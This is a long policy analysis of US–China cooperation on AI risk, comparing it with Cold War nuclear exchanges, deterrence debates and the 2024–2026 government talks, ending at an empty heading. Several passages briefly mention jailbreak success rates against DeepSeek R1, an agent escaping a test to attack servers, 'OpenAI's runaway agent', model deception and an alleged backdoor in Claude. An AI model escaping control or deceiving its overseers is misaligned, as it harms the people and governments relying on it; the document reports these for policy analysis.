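In 1964 two young physicists, Ray Nix from the United States and Yang Fujia from China, worked in the same research group in Copenhagen. Nix went on to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. Yang returned to Fudan University in Shanghai and kept up little-known ties with China's nuclear weapons programme. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026) describes how their friendship helped bring the two countries' weapons scientists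 together. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes.

Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in July 1978, six months before the two countries established full diplomatic relations. He later arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, to become the first Westerner to see China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Chinese engineers there asked Agnew for help with permissive action links. He passed on the request, but American officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

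The laboratories planned a formal exchange in 1994. Hecker wanted to start with basic science to build trust, then move on to weapons safety. Chinese warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside is accidentally set off at one point. In July the State Department approved contacts, and in October Hecker and four colleagues visited the weapons laboratory's headquarters in Mianyang. Their hosts were friendly and frank but didn't mention that China was carrying out a nuclear test that week.

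American officials feared espionage and worried about Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. They therefore kept the exchange away from weapon design and basic science, and had officials from six agencies supervise it. The scientists worked on securing nuclear material, verifying arms agreements, export controls, energy and the environment. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to guard and keep track of nuclear material.

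A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox unintentionally ended the exchange. The committee was investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October 1998 it began investigating the nuclear laboratories too, because a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had details of an advanced American warhead. Its report and the newspaper stories that followed in 1999 accused China of stealing nuclear secrets from the laboratories. The government fired a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, but never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information. China then cut off contact with the laboratories.

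The accusations were partly right. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained American warhead information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American ones. It also recommended assessing the value of scientific contacts before abandoning them, but Congress ignored that advice. According to Hecker, nobody has ever proved that the secrets came from Los Alamos.

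From 2003 on, both sides tried to restart the exchange. A Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration was willing to call it legal, but officials who believed the Cox report would not call it beneficial. The weapons laboratories never resumed their exchange.

Civilian cooperation did better. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hecker tried to interest Chinese colleagues in the threat of nuclear terrorism, but they replied that it was not a problem in China. Several visits and workshops changed their minds. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at eight sites that held radioactive material. In this rare case, American scientists helped persuade Chinese experts that a danger was real and the Chinese government then acted, although the Olympics also gave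 it a strong reason to act.

Hecker also says that Chinese visitors wanted to learn how Americans ran a scientific laboratory more than they wanted particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along American lines. Secrecy rules would not have prevented this. He still thinks the exchange was right, because it gave Americans a view of Chinese nuclear weapons work and a chance to make that work safer. A sceptic could reply that lawful, friendly contact helped a rival build a better weapons programme.

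Some talks continue. On 28 and 29 July 2026, experts from both countries met near Beijing at a nuclear-security centre that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. They discussed AI in nuclear security, new reactor types and attacks on nuclear plants. But NTI, which co-hosted the meeting, acknowledges that rivalry has derailed official work on the subject (NTI 2026). A 2020 review by Brad Roberts, which Hecker cites, found that US–China nuclear dialogues with some official involvement had improved mutual understanding but had not led to lasting policy changes.

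### What restricts AI researchers now

The fears that ended the laboratory exchange now affect AI research, and both governments have added restrictions.

In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical technologies such as AI. In 2025 the House passed a measure that would have denied federal money to many scientists who work with Chinese institutions, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December. Supporters of such rules are still pressing for them, and Hecker compares a recent House report on Energy Department research, *Containment Breach*, to the Cox report.

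In March 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS published rules that would have excluded researchers at many Chinese organisations under American sanctions. Chinese scientific bodies protested, and one withdrew its funding for travel to the conference. The organisers then narrowed the rules, saying they had cited a much broader list than the law required. American visa policy is a more lasting obstacle. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it links to China's military.

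**Travel from China.** After 2013, Chinese restrictions on foreign travel forced Hecker to hold most of his seminars in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would give away secrets. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy, from leaving the country. These controls are mostly informal, so outsiders can't tell how many people they affect.

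The June order that barred Anthropic's non-citizen staff from using its newest models is no longer in force, but the company itself bans Chinese-owned customers. Such policies can also drive researchers away. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, citing the company's hostile statements about China as one of his main reasons.

Staff at leading AI developers sign confidentiality agreements, and prosecutors enforce trade secret law. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Companies therefore have good reason to be careful, but a Chinese-born engineer at an American company may now hesitate to discuss even a safety problem with a former classmate in Beijing.

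### How the AI networks compare with Pugwash

| | Pugwash | AI networks |
|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Soviet members had links to the Kremlin, and some American members advised presidents | Chinese scientists brief senior officials, while Western academics have less access to the White House |
| Independence from employers | Most members worked for universities, academies or governments | Professors can speak freely, but company staff know most about the leading models |
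| State control | Moscow chose and briefed its delegates | Beijing can stop researchers from travelling, and Washington can withhold visas and research money |
| Number of ties | About 430 people had attended by 1967 | Researchers write many joint papers, but only a few dozen people sign each IDAIS statement |
| Shared beliefs | Members agreed that nuclear war would be a catastrophe | Signatories agree that AI could escape control, but many other researchers don't |
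| Time available | Scientists spent two decades preparing to monitor a test ban | A leading model may be out of date within months |

Two of the conditions that helped Cold War scientists also apply fairly well to AI researchers. The same people have met repeatedly since 2023, and some of the Chinese participants can reach their country's leaders, as some Soviet scientists could.

AI researchers are less independent than the Cold War scientists were. Unlike the seismologists who went to Kazakhstan, an OpenAI engineer has commercial secrets to keep, and explaining to Chinese colleagues how the company contains its newest model might break a contract, and perhaps the law. The professors at IDAIS can speak more openly, but they have never trained a model as large as OpenAI's.

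AI scientists also have less to offer governments that want to check on each other. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out. Researchers have no comparable measurement to show in advance whether an AI model will cause harm. The paper concludes that AI researchers should help lead the work on verification, but they can't settle a dispute as seismologists could until they have methods that both governments accept.

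### Do more ties bring more influence?

The number of ties is a poor measure of scientists' influence. Joint AI papers multiplied during the 2010s, yet the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. By contrast, it took only a handful of scientists and one receptive leader to set up the seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Most joint papers don't give their authors access to a government or a reason to discuss safety.

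More contact can even weaken cooperation, because each visit or joint project gives hostile politicians another possible leak to investigate. The nuclear laboratories took 20 years to get from a first visit to a joint demonstration, and their exchange ended less than a year later. A single proven theft through an AI safety exchange could do similar damage, however useful the rest of the work had been.

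Ordinary ties still matter because nobody knows in advance which ones governments will need. When Nix and Yang met in Copenhagen, their countries had no diplomatic relations, and China tested its first atomic bomb that October. Fourteen years later, their friendship helped open Los Alamos to Chinese scientists. If Washington and Beijing keep young AI researchers apart, the two governments may not notice the loss until they need researchers who trust each other.

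## Which similarities favour cooperation on AI?

Networks of scientists are one similarity between the Cold War and today. Others concern the governments themselves, and they have to pass the same test as the differences. A similarity supports the argument from precedent only if it helped cause the earlier cooperation and also holds for AI. Five similarities plausibly meet both conditions.

| Similarity | What it helped to bring about in the Cold War | What it might support for AI |
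|---|---|---|
| One side's accident can harm the other | Coded locks for nuclear weapons, the nuclear accident conventions of 1986 | Warnings about incidents, help with safeguards |
| Two states hold most of the capability | The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 | Joint limits on who else gets dangerous models |
| Both fear third parties | Talks about how each side guarded its weapons | Tests and safeguards against terrorists |
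| Both fear accidental war | The hotline of 1963, the 1971 agreement on accidents | Crisis lines, human control over nuclear launches |
| Both leaderships want to keep control | Coded locks again, since each government wanted a firm grip on its own officers | Methods for keeping AI under its operators' control |

### Kissinger and Allison's argument

Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the 1972 arms agreements, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison described most of these similarities in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" even while each tried to get ahead. Both countries wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. Each feared that terrorists or rogue officers in the other country might seize a weapon, so they told each other how they guarded their own. The two countries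 also agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance.

Kissinger and Allison nevertheless thought the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were "at least as significant as the similarities". They named three: private companies lead the development of AI, inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles, and AI advances too fast for talks that last decades. They dismissed proposals for a six-month pause, a ban on advanced AI and a global regulator, because similar nuclear proposals that required leading states to give up sovereignty had failed. In their view, no great power has ever declined to develop a technology it feared a rival might use against it.

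The ABM Treaty fits that rule, since the superpowers limited missile defences only after developing them. If the rule also holds for AI, the United States and China are more likely to agree on how to use a powerful system than to agree not to build it. Kissinger and Allison proposed a modest first step, in which Presidents Biden and Xi would compare their views of the risks in private, advised by a group of American and Chinese scientists.

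### Accidents and accidental war

Fear of a rival's accidents helped cause cooperation, though sometimes only after a disaster. Both superpowers signed the conventions on nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, when they had already been running reactors for more than 30 years.

The dangers of AI can also cross borders. An agent that escapes from an American test could attack a server in Shenzhen as easily as one in San Francisco. Weak safeguards on Chinese models can hurt Americans too. Knight and Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, cites American government tests of a version of DeepSeek's R1 model from 2025. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful answers from it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for similar American models. Anyone can download R1, so a criminal in either country could use it.

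This similarity gives each government a reason to warn its rival and help it with safeguards, as the United States did with the locks. It gives them less reason to slow their own work, because each usually fears the other side's accidents more than its own.

Fear of accidental war led to the hotline within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways in which AI could increase this danger. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to decide. Both sides could also expect to win a confrontation, either because AI capabilities are hard to measure and they may disagree about which of them is stronger, or because one side doesn't know that hackers have already compromised its forces.

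Neither government wants such a war, but even a simple promise can take a long time to negotiate. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on the hotline faster, but they had just come close to nuclear war.

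### Two powers and everyone else

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They cooperated partly because they were the two leading nuclear powers, and each new nuclear state would have made both less secure.

The United States and China are also far ahead of everyone else in AI, but they do not have the same interest in keeping it from others. Chinese developers publish most of their models, which spreads the technology widely, while the United States tries to keep the best chips from China itself. In this respect, American policy is closer to that of 1946, when the United States was trying to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, than to that of 1968, when the two countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

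China also has reason to dislike the precedent. It tested its first bomb in 1964, denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower scheme and did not join until 1992. In 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao notes that some in Washington see this as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. A shared monopoly is harder to achieve when each side is recruiting its own partners.

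Fear of terrorists and criminals favours cooperation more clearly, but the danger is harder to prevent than it was with nuclear weapons. A terrorist needs plutonium or enriched uranium to make a bomb, and both superpowers had their own military reasons to guard those materials. But a terrorist can simply download an open-weight model and misuse it, and preventing that would require Chinese companies to stop publishing models that bring them users around the world.

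### The wish to stay in control

Leaders in Washington and Beijing want AI that obeys them, much as the superpowers wanted coded locks on nuclear weapons that their own officers could not bypass. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control and urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global rules there, but a president who objects to foreign regulation can still want American AI to follow instructions.

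But the wish for control can also contribute to a race. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might take extreme steps, such as neglecting safety, bringing forward plans to invade Taiwan or merging its AI industry into one national champion. They also think China could build a data centre drawing 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could.

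Leaders who want to control AI at home therefore have a reason to cooperate on methods of control, as long as they do not fear that a rival will use its better-controlled AI against them. The nuclear locks posed less of this problem, because a lock on a Soviet warhead did not help Moscow undermine the American government.

### Where interests meet and part

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and Werner think American and Chinese interests align at the extremes. Both countries would lose if AI escaped human control or a rogue group used it to release a new disease, and both could gain from AI's greatest benefits. Their interests diverge between these extremes, on questions of relative gains and power.

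They point to the nuclear industry as a precedent. American and Soviet companies and agencies competed to sell reactors to developing countries, and their armed forces looked for any advantage, but both governments supported rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. The example shows that rivals can compete and cooperate over the same technology. But that cooperation depended partly on a line between peaceful and military uses that inspectors could police, and Sullivan argues that such a line is much harder to draw for AI.

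Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that it will not use AI to destabilise China. They say export controls have slowed China but cannot stop it from eventually acquiring very powerful AI, so the United States should reach an understanding with China before it fully mobilises its industry. A hawk could draw the opposite conclusion from the same forecast and urge Washington to use its lead while it lasts.

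The United States could easily make and then break a promise not to destabilise China. Brundage and Werner suggest a better way to earn trust, in which the American government pays for large-scale repairs to open-source software. Chinese companies use much of the same software and could check the repairs themselves.

### Sharing methods but not results

Knight and Singer look for cooperation that would be useful without revealing much. They suggest that American and Chinese experts discuss how to search for dangers but keep their findings to themselves.

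One of their examples is a laboratory study of whether AI helps people make dangerous substances. Researchers with different levels of skill would work in a secure facility, some with help from an AI model and some with published literature alone, and the organisers would compare their speed and accuracy. The two countries could exchange rules for laboratory security and ideas for harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, without revealing which prompts draw the most help from a model.

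Knight and Singer would apply a similar rule to safeguards. Experts could discuss filters and restrictions that sit outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. This would protect company secrets but exclude some of the work most relevant to loss of control, such as detecting deception from a model's internal activity. Their plan is therefore better suited to preventing misuse by criminals than to dealing with a deceptive AI system.

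Knight and Singer also offer a more recent precedent than the Cold War. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese authorities first praised the work, then punished him after an international outcry. China later outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that parents pass on to their children and set up a national committee on scientific ethics. Knight and Singer take this as evidence that China will move towards international standards when it shares other countries' view of the risk.

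The case is encouraging for efforts to restrict practices that neither government wants. But China did not have to give up a military or economic lead, and it changed its own rules without asking the United States for anything in return. Knight and Singer's other example, the safety standards that Boeing and Airbus both follow, involves companies from allied countries.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

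*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* looks for shared interests by comparing 44 documents on AI policy, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which the researchers collected in April 2024. They included laws, government standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models, but left out declarations written for foreign audiences. They read each text in its original language and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled any differences by discussion.

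| Degree of overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias, systems that fail in unusual conditions, unexplained decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Outside audits, registration, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
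| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data or computing, liability, pilot schemes |

The United States and China agree most about ordinary product safety, where neither needs the other's help very much. They agree less about dangerous capabilities because they think about them differently. One Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed it with gambling and pornography as illegal content. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the concern was how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already do. Limits on data and computing, which matter most for slowing AI development, are among the topics on which the two countries agree least.

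The sample also makes the comparison lopsided. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump later revoked. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. China has since moved closer to the American view of dangerous capabilities, and its 2025 safety framework warns that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop.

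Cold War cooperation did not depend on similar documents. Soviet leaders rejected the American case against missile defence in 1967 but signed a treaty limiting it five years later. Overlap between American and Chinese documents can help diplomats choose a first topic, but it is much weaker evidence of what either government would give up. The researchers recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep models from non-state groups.

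### Trade, software and supply chains

The United States and China have closer economic and technical ties than the Cold War rivals did. American trade with the Soviet Union peaked at about $4.5 billion in 1979. American trade in goods with China was about $580 billion in 2024, roughly 30 times as much after adjusting for inflation. Researchers in the two countries write papers together, and their programmers rely on the same open-source tools. For example, Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai against OpenAI's runaway agent.

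Close trade ties and shared software don't strengthen the argument from precedent, since the superpowers cooperated without them, but they could make cooperation on AI easier than that argument implies. They mean that a conflict would do more harm to both countries, and that when one country repairs a flaw in software both use, the flaw no longer threatens the other. Trade also gives negotiators more to exchange. If a limit on AI favoured the United States, Washington could compensate China with lower tariffs or access to better chips.

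But dependence also gives each side something to withhold. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and in 2025 China imposed export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for chips and many other products. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that China was responding to American tariffs and that its controls reduced supplies to several countries. A year later the White House was still trying to get shipments back to what it called "appropriate levels".

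Technology that both countries use can also cause suspicion. Xiao writes that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The US government has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment on security grounds.

Economic weapons become less useful as the target finds other suppliers. The United States stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Moscow bought from Argentina and others instead. Chip controls have similarly pushed Chinese developers to do more with less computing power, as Brundage and Werner point out. Each round of restrictions gives both countries a reason to depend on each other less, so trade between them may become less useful for reaching an AI agreement.

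In September 2026 Xiao urged both governments not to impose new restrictions just before their AI talks. In November the United States tightened its chip export limits shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The two leaders kept their trade truce anyway and agreed in principle to "minimum guardrails" for AI. Economic pressure did not stop them from talking, perhaps because each could hurt the other if the truce collapsed.

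The shared supply chain also runs through Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is a likely place for a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in fighting.

### Could each side disable the other's AI projects?

Some writers think the two countries have a stronger reason to bargain. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, argued that neither power would let the other build superintelligence alone. A country that feared its rival would dominate it, or lose control of the AI, would sabotage the project first. It might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then escalate to cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI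 malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this kind of deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". A government that expects sabotage has reason to show its rival that it is not making a bid for dominance. It also has reason to accept inspections, because a rival that can see what it is doing is less likely to attack by mistake.

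The worked example from earlier shows when such a threat would succeed. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, a country gets 50 if both show restraint and an average of 80 if it races alone. Suppose its rival can wreck the project with probability q. If sabotage leaves the racing country with nothing, racing is worth 80 × (1 − q), and restraint is better once q exceeds 37.5 per cent. But if sabotage only puts the country back where restraint would have left it, racing is worth

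80 × (1 − q) + 50 × q,

which is more than 50 unless sabotage is certain to succeed. The threat therefore works only if sabotage costs a country more than restraint does. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues raised this objection in words, writing that a country which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that doing so would reveal its intentions and invite tougher measures.

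Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it and can still hit back. AI progress has no event that obvious, and a country may not know how advanced its rival's system is or who sabotaged its own. Sabotage could also escalate, and they note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

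Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their proposal relies on stopping a project early, so it does not need a guaranteed counterattack or proof of who was responsible. They suggest a red line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to act. It may be hard to tell when a project crosses this line, because AI agents already do much of the engineering at leading laboratories and full automation could arrive gradually.

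*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers such a standoff a possible default, but stable only if each country can see and disable the other's projects. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what runs inside it, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than supporters of this kind of deterrence admit. Better computer security could also make the standoff more dangerous because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, a country that could no longer hack into a rival's project would have only missiles left to disable it.

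The idea has little historical support. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their plan to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered ways to stop China from building a bomb, including military action, and sounded out Moscow. Khrushchev was not interested, nobody attacked, and China tested its bomb the next year. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war today over a rival's seemingly harmless research. They think war could happen if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

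In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. He says peace during the Cold War depended on neither superpower being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM would have each side constantly ready to strike first. He also thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

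Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to work together against dangers such as terrorist biological weapons. Under his plan, each country would also protect its data centres, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to limit that protection so that the threat of sabotage remains. The disagreement depends largely on how AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no single advance would tempt a rival to strike. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead instead, the promise would matter most, but the other country would also be most tempted to break it.

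## What have US–China talks on AI produced, and where did they stop?

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and their leaders met three times between May and November 2026. This short record is the only direct evidence of whether the differences between AI and the Cold War dangers affect what the two governments will agree to.

### What the differences predict

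If AI accidents resemble an outside threat, Washington and Beijing should find it fairly easy to agree to warn each other about them and to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals.

Safety methods can make a model more capable, so the two countries will probably do little technical work together. Neither is likely to accept a limit on AI development, because both want the technology that creates the danger. Officials and experts also disagree about how large the danger is, so negotiators will probably avoid naming a point at which AI becomes too dangerous. Companies build the models, so any measure that needs their help is likely to be delayed, even after both governments agree to it.

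### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

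The two governments wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Chinese officials saw it partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. American officials saw it as specialist work on managing risk. Both sides called the talks "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*), but they issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the United States raised Chinese misuse of AI and China objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

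Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement did not define human control or provide for any checks. In 2026, Asia Society still called it the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

The Geneva talks and the State Department envoy's post both ended with the change of president in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes a former official who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Xiao points out that the two governments then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

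### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The US government's attitude changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The model alarmed officials in both countries, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May they quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue between their governments.

In an interview on 14 May, Treasury secretary Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead, and said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead.

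The leaders discussed AI even though relations were poor, so the talks did not depend on settling other disputes first. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several recent disputes, including American sanctions on Chinese companies over Iran and the White House's accusation that Chinese companies were stealing AI secrets. Two days before Trump landed, American prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

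### The Washington agreement, September 2026

Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for a weekend of talks to prepare for Xi's state visit. On 20 September Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, notes that Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Four days later China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

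Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own version of what the leaders had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

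| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
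| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two texts are nearly the same in substance. Both contain promises of talks and a way to send warnings, but neither requires a government to report anything specific.

The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text doesn't use the term, and neither does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Trump uses it for AI in general, but researchers use it more narrowly. In the narrower sense, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover an ordinary AI agent that broke into a foreign company's network. Neither government seems to intend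 that exclusion, but a detailed agreement would need one definition.

AI is seventh of the eight items on China's list, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. According to a separate paragraph, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if a military system malfunctioned, because the officers responding would need to talk to each other.

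Chinese officials later described the dialogue as part of a wider effort to govern AI. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman called it integral to a stable relationship with the United States, but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". Trump opposes global rules, so the governments have agreed to hold a dialogue but not on what it should lead to.

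### What is missing from the incident channel

The published terms leave out almost everything an official would need to use the channel. Berkowitz points out that they don't specify which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report should contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government had publicly said, as of mid-November, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

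The 1963 hotline memorandum, by contrast, specified the cable route, the equipment and how the United States and the Soviet Union would share the cost. The hotline began operating on 30 August 1963, 71 days after they signed. By 5 December 2026, equally long after Xi's state visit ended, there was no public sign that the AI channel was working. The comparison is a little unfair to the recent negotiators, because the 1963 negotiators had spent months on the details before signing.

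Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from July 2026, recommends a voluntary channel that carries only technical information about shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft of a model by a third party. Officials would handle deliberate attacks by either government outside this channel. They would also exchange routine messages through it, so that whoever received the first real warning would already have used the system.

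In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding regular meetings, modelled on the maritime safety talks that the two militaries began in 1998. They argue that such talks can last if they follow a schedule, keep to a narrow subject and are useful to both sides. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

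An article on China-US Focus written after the Geneva meeting doubted that an AI hotline would be worth much, given the problems with earlier US–China crisis lines. In February 2023, for example, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and Beijing refused. An AI incident might be less sensitive, particularly if a company caused it, but Chinese officials would still have to answer a message when they might suspect an attack.

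### Did the November session take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent department" without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no date for a separate session.

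Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither the official Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks the next day mention a session of the dialogue or progress on the channel. No announcement has confirmed the November session, though officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

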